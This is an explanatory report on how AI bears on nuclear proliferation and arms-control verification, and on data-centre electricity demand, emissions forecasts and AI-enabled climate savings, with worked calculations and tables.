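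## AI, the spread of nuclear weapons and the monitoring of limits

Fearon expects nuclear weapons to still protect a country that has fallen behind in AI. If so, more countries may want them. AI could also change how easily countries can get these weapons. AI data centres are reviving the nuclear power industry, and AI systems might help engineers with weapons work. But software that reads satellite images and trade records could help inspectors detect secret programmes or broken commitments.

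The evidence is strongest for monitoring, where researchers have published results from real images and records, but monitoring reduces danger only if governments act on the findings. The revival of nuclear power is also well documented, but its link to the spread of weapons is weak because the main deals are in the United States, which already has nuclear weapons. Many specialists worry that AI could help with weapons work, though no public case shows that it has brought anyone closer to a bomb.

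### Nuclear power for data centres

Data centres need electricity around the clock, and technology companies have become some of the nuclear industry's most important customers. The Associated Press' *U.S. is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) describes an unprecedented attempt to reopen three closed American plants. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* gives their combined capacity as 2.25 gigawatts. Microsoft and Google are backing two of them. The third, Palisades in Michigan, has long-term contracts with rural electricity cooperatives.

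| Announced | Buyer | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Microsoft | 20 years of power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania (835 MW) |
| October 2024 | Google | Up to 500 MW from new Kairos Power reactors by 2035 |
| October 2024 | Amazon | Investment in X-energy, with a goal of 5,000 MW of new reactors by 2039 |
| June 2025 | Meta | 20 years of output from the Clinton plant, Illinois (about 1,100 MW) |
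| October 2025 | Google | 25 years of power from the restarted Duane Arnold plant, Iowa (615 MW) |
| January 2026 | Meta | Over 2,600 MW from three Vistra plants, and support for up to 8 TerraPower and 16 Oklo reactors |
| October 2026 | Google | 890 MW of new nuclear capacity with Constellation |
| October 2026 | Oracle | Output from the Point Beach plant, Wisconsin |

Meta's January nuclear deals total up to 6.6 GW by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*. Much of that is existing capacity. Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026) lists the Vistra part as 2,176 MW that two Ohio plants already generate and 433 MW from raising the output of three plants.

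### Why enrichment matters more than reactors

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for ordinary reactor fuel and usually to about 90% for weapons. The same kind of plant can do both, but a reactor can't enrich uranium. Reactors create plutonium in their used fuel, but extracting it takes a separate reprocessing plant, and international inspectors keep count of the fuel. No country is known to have built its first bomb with material from a commercial power reactor under inspection.

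Shaw and colleagues report that fuelling one 1,000 MW reactor for a year takes at least 100,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A single bomb requires a small fraction of that. A plant built to supply one reactor could therefore support a weapons programme if its owner expelled the inspectors, and a secret plant could be far smaller than a commercial one. In Iran, for example, the enrichment plants, which Israel and the United States bombed, have caused much more alarm than the power reactor at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel.

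At 100,000 units per GW, the 6.6 GW in Meta's January deals would need about 660,000 units a year. The world can already supply roughly 60 million a year, so the deals would use around 1% of existing capacity and give a new country little reason to start enriching uranium. The risk would come from a wider nuclear revival in which countries without nuclear weapons build reactors and then insist on making their own fuel.

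Newer fuels make this a little more worrying. The four developers of new reactor designs in the table (Kairos, X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo) plan to use uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which allows smaller reactors that run longer between refuellings. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, compared with about two-thirds for ordinary fuel, so other countries would have less warning if a government broke its promises and enriched this fuel for weapons.

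Scott Kemp and four colleagues went further in *Science* in 2024, arguing that some of this fuel might be usable in a weapon without more enrichment, and that governments should either lower the permitted enrichment level or guard the fuel much more heavily. Defenders of the fuel can point out that 20% has been the international dividing line between low and high enrichment for decades. Inside the United States, the disagreement is mostly about theft, since more sites would hold material worth stealing. Exporting these reactors, or the plants that make their fuel, would have more effect on how many states have nuclear weapons.

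### Could AI help someone build a bomb?

Obtaining fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, is the largest technological barrier to building a nuclear weapon. Several of the specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared that AI and advanced manufacturing could lower this barrier by making secret enrichment easier. An AI system might pass on know-how that engineers normally gain only from experience, or steer a research programme away from dead ends. But the specialists also emphasised how difficult it is to create and sustain a weapons programme.

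Libya's experience shows how little designs can achieve by themselves. By 2003 it had bought centrifuge plans, thousands of parts and weapon drawings from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it still had not enriched any useful amount of uranium. It had too few people who could make the equipment work, and AI might partly make up for that shortage. A state with factories, uranium and several years to spare would probably benefit most from such help. A terrorist group could hardly build an enrichment plant even with excellent advice, so it would have to steal or buy fissile material.

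Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 1% chance of obtaining fissile material and, if it does, a 50% chance of turning it into a weapon. Advice that guaranteed success in building the weapon would raise the group's overall chance from 0.5% to 1%. Help that raised its chance of obtaining the material tenfold, to 10%, would raise the overall chance to 5%. AI developers who block questions about weapon design but not about enrichment or smuggling would be restricting help with the less important step.

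Developers have trouble testing for any of this because US law keeps much of the relevant knowledge secret, and staff without security clearances may not recognise a dangerous answer. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 safety report on the model o1 that its nuclear tests used only unclassified information. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, has the expertise and began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting in 2024. A presidential memorandum that October directed the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, to develop ways of testing AI models for nuclear risks.

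In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with the NNSA and American weapons laboratories, that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. On a few hundred artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms. This result is promising, but the test was small. By the rule of thumb used earlier, even 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms would be compatible with a false alarm rate of 1%, or 10,000 wrongly flagged in every million harmless conversations. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of news from the Middle East, which a second layer of review had to clear.

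The NNSA's test results are secret, so outsiders can't judge how much an unfiltered model would help. The classifier also protects only the services that run it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without a monitor, and a government with a weapons programme would have good reasons to avoid asking an American company's chatbot for help. Controls on centrifuge parts and fissile material work regardless of which model a buyer has used.

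### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump wanted a new treaty, and American officials objected that New START ignored Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament negotiations at that stage. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

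The end of New START also removed its rules for checking compliance. According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the data they exchanged filled about 100 pages. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. But until the treaty ended, both countries were still bound by a promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* counts that promise among the losses.

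The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force, and so are the inspections of countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the collapse of last-minute efforts to disagreement over Iran. Negotiators had already weakened the text a great deal. An early draft mentioned human control over nuclear weapons and interference with command systems, but the fourth revision dropped both.

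Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three large nuclear powers, and suggests that agreements about AI and nuclear weapons might be easier to reach. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association saw one possible opening, because Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries must first make deep cuts.

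### Counting bombers without inspectors

Any near-term agreement would have to rely on satellites and software for much of the checking, because inspectors are unwelcome. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes a system that both sides would actively assist. It would count nuclear bombers as follows.

1. A radar satellite takes an image of an air base.
2. Software finds the aircraft in the image, sorts them by type and counts the nuclear bombers.
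3. When the sky clears, the system directs a sharper optical satellite to the base to read codes painted on the bombers.
4. Inspectors compare the codes with a shared list of where each bomber should be, and ask the other government to explain any difference.

The codes stop inspectors from counting one bomber twice after it flies to another base. Morić and Korda illustrate the second step with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which an algorithm picked out aeroplanes and helicopters.

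In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained software for a related task, finding Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite images of about 90,000 km². People then checked the candidates the software had selected. The search took 42 minutes, compared with about 60 hours for analysts working without the software, and both methods were about 90% accurate.

An accuracy of 90% would be poor for a single count but might be good enough over many. If a country has 60 bombers and the software recognises each with 90% probability, it will find 54 on average in one image. If errors are independent across three images, the chance of missing a particular bomber in all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. More images don't help with a bomber under a roof, because the software will miss it every time.

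Large violations would be hard to hide even without AI. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department was highly confident that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Better software would help detect such small violations only if the evidence were visible in satellite images. A warhead and a decoy of the same shape look the same in those images, and Morić and Korda accept that their system could establish only an upper bound on the number of warheads.

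### Searching for undeclared sites

Checking a known air base is easier than finding a secret factory. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), international inspectors learn about undeclared nuclear sites through tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited analysis. AI could help inspectors examine far more material.

Trade records are one source of evidence about secret nuclear programmes, because suppliers' shipments leave records even when the suppliers hide behind front companies and forged documents. In 2019 and 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the research group C4ADS applied machine learning to more than 4 million records and found 50 new leads for human review, or about one for every 80,000 records. Shaw and colleagues, who describe the project, add that automated data preparation helped to identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies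 and people as earlier manual work. The figures don't show how many of these were breaking any rules.

Combining sources can narrow the search further. Analysts led by Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute used a 2013 North Korean propaganda video to build a computer model of a missile-launcher factory. They used defectors' accounts and satellite images to find two buildings with matching windows. People did the matching, but software could probably do more of it now. Inside declared facilities, software can also check sensor readings for unexpected changes, such as a rise in radiation where nothing should have moved.

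The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists verification support among the lower-risk uses of AI. This seems right, because an inspector who receives a doubtful result has days or weeks to check it, while an officer at a warning centre has minutes. The Federation also warns against letting such tools gradually spread into more sensitive work.

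### Deception, false accusations and refusal

A government could try to deceive monitoring satellites by putting an inflatable missile in an empty silo, covering a full one, or loading missiles while no satellite is overhead, since orbits are predictable. An American estimate from 2000 put the loading time for one large Russian missile at about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more often than that. Cheating on a large scale would take many such tricks over several years, and each one could fail. A government that wanted only a handful of extra warheads would have a much better chance of avoiding detection.

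Monitoring software can lead to false accusations even when its error rate is low. A program that checks 10,000 buildings a month for signs of secret nuclear work and wrongly flags 0.1% of them would produce ten false suspicions a month about a completely honest country. If reviewers dismiss nine in ten, one a month still reaches a government that may be inclined to believe it. Human analysts have made the same mistake. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but an American team that visited in May 1999 found empty tunnels. An agreement that relies on remote monitoring has no equivalent of that visit, so it would need some other way to settle disputes, such as the joint commission that Morić and Korda recommend.

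Governments may refuse to share the data that monitoring needs, such as lists of bomber locations and images of open silos. Russia opposes intrusive inspections, and it has had another reason to hide its bombers since Ukrainian drones struck them on their airfields in June 2025. Cryptography might help a little. One specialist interviewed by Shaw and colleagues imagined electronic tags that prove a country's weapons are inside a declared area without revealing exactly where, but nobody has shown that a nuclear state would accept them.

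UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could also act alone, by publishing data and opening its sites to commercial satellites. Rivals would suspect it of being selective about what it showed. Still, a state that had published its bomber codes would attract attention if it stopped, and Morić and Korda consider a refusal to cooperate a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen could start with an even simpler step, a renewed promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites, which would not require anyone to share a list or admit an inspector.

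## AI's electricity demand and its emissions

Despite the reactor deals, nuclear power will probably supply only about a tenth of the electricity that the world's data centres use in 2030, while gas and coal supply about half (International Energy Agency, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, April 2026). The carbon dioxide from burning this gas and coal is AI's most direct contribution to climate change.

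Many published electricity figures cover all data centres, which also store photos, process payments and run company websites. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. The IEA's figures imply that about 150 TWh of this went to AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of servers built around specialised AI chips. This split is approximate, because some AI runs on ordinary servers and some AI chips do other work.

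### How to build a forecast

The IEA starts with the number of servers that manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship. It then estimates how much power each server draws, how busy it is and how much extra electricity the building needs. In simplified form:

electricity use = *N* × (*I* + *u* × (*M* − *I*)) × hours × PUE

*N* is the number of servers or chips, *I* is the power each one draws when idle, *M* is the power each draws at full load, and *u* is utilisation, the share of capacity in use. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The world average was 1.38 in 2025, so each kilowatt-hour of computing needed another 0.38 for cooling and other overhead. Emissions are the resulting electricity use multiplied by the carbon intensity of the supply, in kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

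This example uses a million AI chips. One of Nvidia's Blackwell racks holds 72 chips and needs about 130 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including the rack's other equipment. The other values below are assumptions.

| Step | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 0.4 kW idle, 1.8 kW at full load | 1.8 GW if every chip is busy |
| Utilisation | 60% | 1.24 GW on average |
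| Hours in a year | 8,760 | 10.9 TWh |
| Cooling and other overhead | PUE of 1.2 | 13.0 TWh |
| Carbon intensity | 0.4 kg per kWh | 5.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide |

Raising chip utilisation to 90% would increase the emissions by a third, and running the same chips mostly on coal power could double them. Companies publish little about how busy their chips are, so forecasters have to estimate utilisation.

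### How fast demand is growing

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more, while total world electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. All data centres together still accounted for less than 2% of world electricity use in 2025. The world total was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

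In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, data centres use 945 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026) shows that, in this projection, AI-focused data centres triple their use to about 465 TWh, about half of the data-centre total, while conventional ones increase theirs by about 40%.

The IEA has three other cases. Lift-Off assumes faster adoption of AI and fewer obstacles to building data centres, Headwinds assumes slower adoption and less investment, and High Efficiency assumes the same demand for AI as the Base Case but less electricity per task. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 2,354 TWh a year by 2035, about 7% of world electricity use. All of these figures cover every kind of data centre, not just those used for AI.

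| Forecast | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) | Yearly growth, 2030–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Headwinds | 833 | 942 | 2.5% |
| IEA, High Efficiency | 868 | 1,013 | 3.1% |
| IEA, Base Case | 945 | 1,193 | 4.8% |
| IEA, Lift-Off | 1,008 | 1,637 | 10.2% |
| BloombergNEF | not given | 2,354 | not given |

BloombergNEF's figure for 2035 is about twice the IEA's Base Case and very close to what data centres would use if their electricity demand kept growing at 2025's rate of 17% a year for ten years. In the Base Case, growth averages 14% a year until 2030 and then drops below 5%. The IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory, and the industry's projections of server shipments run only about five years ahead. The sharp slowdown after 2030 is therefore the least certain part of the forecast.

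### Why forecasts disagree

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, down from 33 times as much a year earlier. Even if each query used 1 watt-hour, about four times the Gemini figure, ten billion queries a day (roughly the number of internet searches worldwide) would use only about 3.6 TWh a year.

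AI agents use far more electricity than chatbots answering simple questions. The IEA estimates that an agent uses about 50 watt-hours to reason through a moderately complex task, counting only the AI chips. Ten billion such tasks a day would take about 180 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Forecasters have to guess how many tasks people will give to agents and how quickly the energy per task will fall. These are connected because using less energy per task makes AI cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it. This is an example of the rebound effect, in which extra consumption caused by an efficiency gain offsets part or all of the saving.

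**Bottlenecks.** AI chips need a special kind of memory, and analysts think factories can make enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Transformers take two to three years to be delivered and gas turbines take around five, while a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places. The IEA's 2025 report projected that data-centre electricity demand would triple by 2030 in its high-growth Lift-Off case. Because of these shortages, the Lift-Off projection for 2030 is now only 7% above the Base Case. Forecasts that assume manufacturers and grid operators will catch up quickly will be much higher.

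**Speculative projects.** By January 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 230 GW of large loads, mostly data centres, to the main Texas grid, up from 63 GW in December 2024. The grid's record peak demand is 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers have reason to join several queues and build wherever they can get power first. When an Ohio utility began requiring financial commitments from applicants, its queue shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, BloombergNEF reports. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) concludes that forecasts based on connection requests are too high, unlike those based on hardware shipments.

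Forecasts also change quickly. In December 2025, BloombergNEF raised its forecast of American data-centre demand in 2035 from 78 GW to 106 GW (Marshall, 2025, *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*). By July 2026 it had raised the forecast to 194 GW, or about 20% of US power (TechSpot, 2026, *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*). Figures in gigawatts usually describe capacity, and the IEA estimates that data centres use on average about 48% of theirs. At that rate, 194 GW would mean about 820 TWh a year, rather than the 1,700 TWh they would use at full power.

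### What generates the electricity

In the IEA's Base Case, renewables supply a little over a third of the world's data-centre electricity in 2030. Gas supplies about 30% and coal about 20%, mainly in China. The two largest users have very different mixes. The shares in the table come from the IEA's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, and the carbon intensities are rough estimates based on those shares.

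| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre use in 2025 | 224 TWh | 117 TWh |
| Projected use in 2030 | 426 TWh | 277 TWh |
| Main sources | Gas (over 40%), renewables (24%), nuclear (20%), coal (15%) | Coal (nearly 70%), then renewables and nuclear |
| Approximate carbon intensity | 0.35 kg per kWh | 0.7 kg per kWh |
| Extra yearly emissions by 2030 with the same mix | 70 million tonnes | 110 million tonnes |

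China's data centres would add less electricity demand than American ones but emit more carbon dioxide. The estimate of China's emissions is probably too high, because both coal and renewables are likely to meet the new demand, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*.

The American figure may be too low, because new demand isn't met by the average mix of power sources. Carter and colleagues modelled what would happen if US data centres grew faster than they had previously assumed. Developers could not build many more power plants by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants would run more and meet 55 to 85% of the extra demand. By 2035 developers would have had time to add solar or gas plants, depending on prices. Emissions from the US power sector that year would be 6 to 13% (about 60 to 150 million tonnes) higher than with slower data-centre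 growth, but still lower than in 2024.

BloombergNEF took a similar view of the whole world in 2025. Bloomberg's *AI to Prop Up Fossil Fuels and Slow Emissions Decline, BNEF Says* reports that BloombergNEF expected fossil fuels to generate almost two-thirds of the additional electricity for data centres by 2035, partly because demand from data centres would keep old plants open. The IEA expects renewables to play a larger role. Some of this disagreement may be about attribution. If a new solar farm supplies a data centre instead of replacing a coal plant, one analyst can count the data centre as solar-powered while another attributes the coal plant's emissions to it.

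### Gas plants built for data centres

Grid connections are slow, so many American developers plan to generate their own power. The insurance broker Howden found that data centres' power demand is growing 19% a year while the grid is growing 2% (cited in Arshad, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, 2026). BloombergNEF has counted 181 GW of gas plants announced alongside data centres, including 165 GW in the United States (EconoTimes, *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, 2026).

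BloombergNEF estimates that the American plants would emit 345 million tonnes a year if developers built and ran them all. That is about a quarter of the US power sector's 2024 emissions, which Carter and colleagues put at 1,389 million tonnes. Developers are very unlikely to build all of the plants soon. Gas turbines of this kind emit roughly 0.5 kg per kilowatt-hour, so plants emitting 345 million tonnes would generate about 700 TWh a year, three times what all US data centres used in 2025. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres worldwide by 2030. It tracked 63 planned plants by satellite and, in February 2026, found no sign of construction for three-quarters of their capacity.

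These plants will also generate less electricity than their capacity suggests. A gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time, so a data centre that needs 1 GW without interruption has to install 1.3 to 1.7 GW.

Many developers describe their gas plants as temporary, for use until they connect to the grid. One data centre in Tennessee, which had more than 400 MW of turbines, did scale them back once it had a 150 MW grid connection. But an owner who has already paid for a plant has a reason to keep using it. At the IEA's assumed gas price of $4 per million British thermal units and an efficiency of 40%, the fuel for one megawatt-hour costs about $34. Large industrial users pay at least $60 for a megawatt-hour from the grid, even in cheap states such as Texas. Construction costs make on-site power more expensive than grid power overall, but switching to the grid doesn't recover them.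 BloombergNEF warns that this could lock in fossil fuels.

If 20 GW of these plants ran at half capacity, they would emit about 44 million tonnes a year. That adds up to 0.2 billion tonnes if they close after five years and 1.3 billion if they run for 30. Rules that require them to close on time could therefore prevent most of their emissions.

### From electricity to warming

An extra 500 TWh a year is slightly more than data centres as a whole would add between 2025 and 2030 in the Base Case, and slightly more than AI-focused ones would use in 2030. At 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the calculation is

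500 billion kWh × 0.4 kg = 200 million tonnes a year

Ten years of this adds up to 2 billion tonnes. Using the IPCC's central figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the warming is

0.45 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.0009 °C

or about a thousandth of a degree. The table repeats the calculation for larger amounts and compares them with the world's total carbon dioxide emissions, which will reach 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026 according to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That total includes deforestation and other changes in land use.

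| Ten years of emissions from | Billion tonnes a year | Share of world total | Warming (likely range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra 500 TWh a year | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.0009 °C (0.0005–0.0013) |
| All data centres, IEA projection for 2035 | 0.35 | 0.8% | 0.0016 °C (0.0009–0.0022) |
| All data centres, BloombergNEF's 2,354 TWh | 0.94 | 2.2% | 0.004 °C (0.003–0.006) |
| An extra 5,000 TWh a year | 2 | 4.6% | 0.009 °C (0.005–0.013) |
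| The whole world at the 2026 rate | 43.3 | 100% | 0.19 °C (0.12–0.27) |

All rows use an emissions rate of 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour except the IEA projection, which works out to about 0.3 because the IEA expects cleaner power by 2035. If coal supplied all 5,000 TWh, the warming would be about 0.02 °C. The table leaves out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings, as well as methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines, so the full effect is somewhat larger.

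Comparisons with countries can make the same emissions sound much bigger. The 400 largest US data centres emitted more greenhouse gas in one year than Denmark, even before the AI boom had fully begun, according to a Harvard study described in the Associated Press' *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026). But Denmark produces less than 0.1% of the world's emissions. The yearly change in the world total is a more useful comparison. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions this year, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use. That is about 150 million tonnes, three-quarters of the yearly emissions from an extra 500 TWh of electricity.

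### The effect on catastrophic risk

Data centres' direct emissions are too small to turn moderate warming into extreme warming. At the 350 million tonnes a year the IEA projects, they would take more than 6,000 years to warm the planet by 1 °C.

Small amounts of warming could still matter if the climate has thresholds, such as a temperature at which a large ice sheet begins an irreversible collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that crossing one threshold would be catastrophic, that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 4 °C, and that the world is heading for 2.2 °C. The chance of crossing it is then 10%. An extra 0.001 °C raises the chance to 10.05% (a risk multiplier *m* of 1.005), and an extra 0.009 °C raises it to 10.45% (*m* = 1.045).

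A multiplier of 1.005 is small, but an extra twentieth of a percentage point of risk matters if the outcome is catastrophic. Almost every industry could also use its small share of total emissions as an excuse. BloombergNEF's forecast would put data centres' emissions roughly level with those of today's airlines, and few people think governments should ignore aviation. Still, on these numbers, AI's direct emissions are a minor part of catastrophic climate risk. AI's effect on the other 99% of emissions could easily be larger, in either direction, and company climate pledges could reduce the direct share.

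### If growth becomes explosive

If AI starts automating research and much of the economy, as some people expect, a forecast based on five years of server orders could be badly wrong after 2030. The IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after that date. To estimate the effect, we can suppose that AI-focused data centres keep growing at 2025's rate of 50% a year, starting from 150 TWh, and that the carbon intensity stays at 0.4 kg per kWh.

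| | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused electricity use | 1,140 TWh | 8,650 TWh | 65,700 TWh |
| Emissions that year | 0.5 billion tonnes | 3.5 billion tonnes | 26 billion tonnes |
| Warming from all emissions since 2025 | 0.0005 °C | 0.005 °C | 0.035 °C |

Even on this path, the accumulated warming would be only about 0.005 °C by 2035. By 2040, though, AI would use more than twice as much electricity as the whole world did in 2025, and its emissions would add about 0.12 °C per decade even if demand then stopped growing. The objection is correct that explosive growth could make direct emissions a serious climate problem, but this would take around 15 years of such growth, powered largely by fossil fuels.

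Both conditions are hard to meet. Generating 65,700 TWh would take 7,500 GW of power plants running continuously. The leading makers of gas turbines can produce 50 to 60 GW a year, so they would need more than a century to supply that much capacity. Advanced AI might design and run factories that remove this limit, but those factories could also make solar panels, batteries and reactors. Solar power is already on course to generate about 600 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025. If 90% of AI's electricity came from sources with almost no emissions and the rest from coal or gas, the warming by 2040 would fall to less than 0.01 °C.

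Explosive growth would also increase energy use outside data centres, in factories, mines and transport. The IEA estimates that a more ordinary boost to economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. If fossil emissions rose by the same percentage from their 2026 level, that would add 0.4 to 1.5 billion tonnes a year, more than the 0.35 billion the IEA projects for data centres. A much larger boom could raise emissions far more. Whether it did would depend mostly on which power plants and factories people built during the boom, since many would still be running decades later.

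## AI's effect on emission cuts and climate policy

The IEA projects that data centres will cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. AI could also affect emissions from other sources by helping people burn less fuel or more. So far, researchers have measured savings in individual buildings and on some flights, but the often-quoted savings of billions of tonnes are projections.

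### How AI could save fuel

Wind and solar output changes with the weather, so grid operators keep backup plants ready in case their forecasts are wrong. If a forecast of tomorrow's wind power could be off by 5 GW, the operator needs about 5 GW of backup, often from gas plants that burn fuel on standby. Better forecasts reduce that need. Software can also calculate how much power a line can safely carry in the current weather, since wind cools the cables. The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could save the electricity sector up to $110 billion a year and free up 175 GW of transmission capacity if companies adopted them widely.

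AI software can predict the outdoor temperature and when people will be in a building, then choose the heating schedule that uses the least energy while keeping the rooms comfortable. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that this saves around 10% of the energy, that better routes and driving save 5 to 10%, and that a better fuel mix in cement making saves just over 2%. AI can also find methane leaks in satellite data, so that oil and gas companies can repair them sooner.

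Research on batteries and materials could matter more in the long run. In 2024, Microsoft and an American national laboratory used AI and simulations to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials down to 18, then made and tested one that might need up to 70% less lithium. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's GNoME tool has predicted more than 2 million crystal structures. But someone still has to make each promising material, test it and manufacture it at a competitive price, which usually takes years.

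### One saving, from baseline to result

Some of the best evidence comes from aviation. Aircraft exhaust can form contrails, thin clouds that trap heat, especially at night. By one 2021 estimate, contrails cause roughly 2% of the heating effect of all human activity, with a wide margin of error. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-week trial in early 2025 that tested whether AI forecasts could help American Airlines avoid creating contrails on night flights to Europe.

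1. The researchers randomly assigned each route to a treatment or control group, and reassigned it every two to three weeks.
2. A machine-learning model used weather forecasts to predict where contrails would form.
3. If a treatment flight was likely to cause enough warming, planning software offered the airline's dispatcher a route that avoided some of the contrails. The dispatcher could ignore it.
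4. After the trial, another program matched contrails in satellite images to the flights that had made them.

For every 100 km of contrail the control flights made, the eligible treatment flights made about 88 km over the same distance flown, a reduction of 11.6%. The 112 flights that followed the new route as planned made 38 km, a reduction of 62%. Fuel use did not change measurably.

The overall reduction may be slightly inflated by chance. Those 112 flights were 9% of the 1,232 eligible ones, so a 62% cut on them would reduce the total by less than 6%. Dispatchers may also have accepted the new routes mostly on flights with more contrails to avoid, and some other flights partly followed the new routes, which could explain some of the difference. The trial measured contrails, not warming, but it still shows a real effect. The effect was small because dispatchers chose the new route for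 only 15.4% of eligible flights.

Building trials often have a weaker baseline. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that AI control cut heating and cooling energy by 20.9% in one occupied house in Indiana. Results from larger buildings are harder to trust. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) reports that 46 of 80 field trials in commercial buildings controlled only part of the building, and none of the 46 accounted for heat flowing in from the other rooms.

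In one simulation of five cold days, smarter control cut the cost of heating one part of a building from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. But the cooler rooms drew heat from neighbouring rooms, whose heating cost rose from $30.49 to $31.70. The whole building saved only $0.62, or 1.5%.

### The billion-tonne projections

The IEA estimates that existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about four times the emissions it projects for data centres. This estimate, from the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case, excludes research breakthroughs but assumes that companies and households adopt the applications widely. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure such adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the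 biggest barrier.

Stern and colleagues project a much larger saving, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors. Their figures are in carbon dioxide equivalent, which includes other greenhouse gases.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | AI raises the output of each solar panel and wind turbine by up to 20% |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | AI makes alternatives tastier and cheaper, and their market share rises from 8–14% to between 18% and 50% |
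| Cars | 0.5–0.6 | AI makes shared rides more common and electric cars more affordable |

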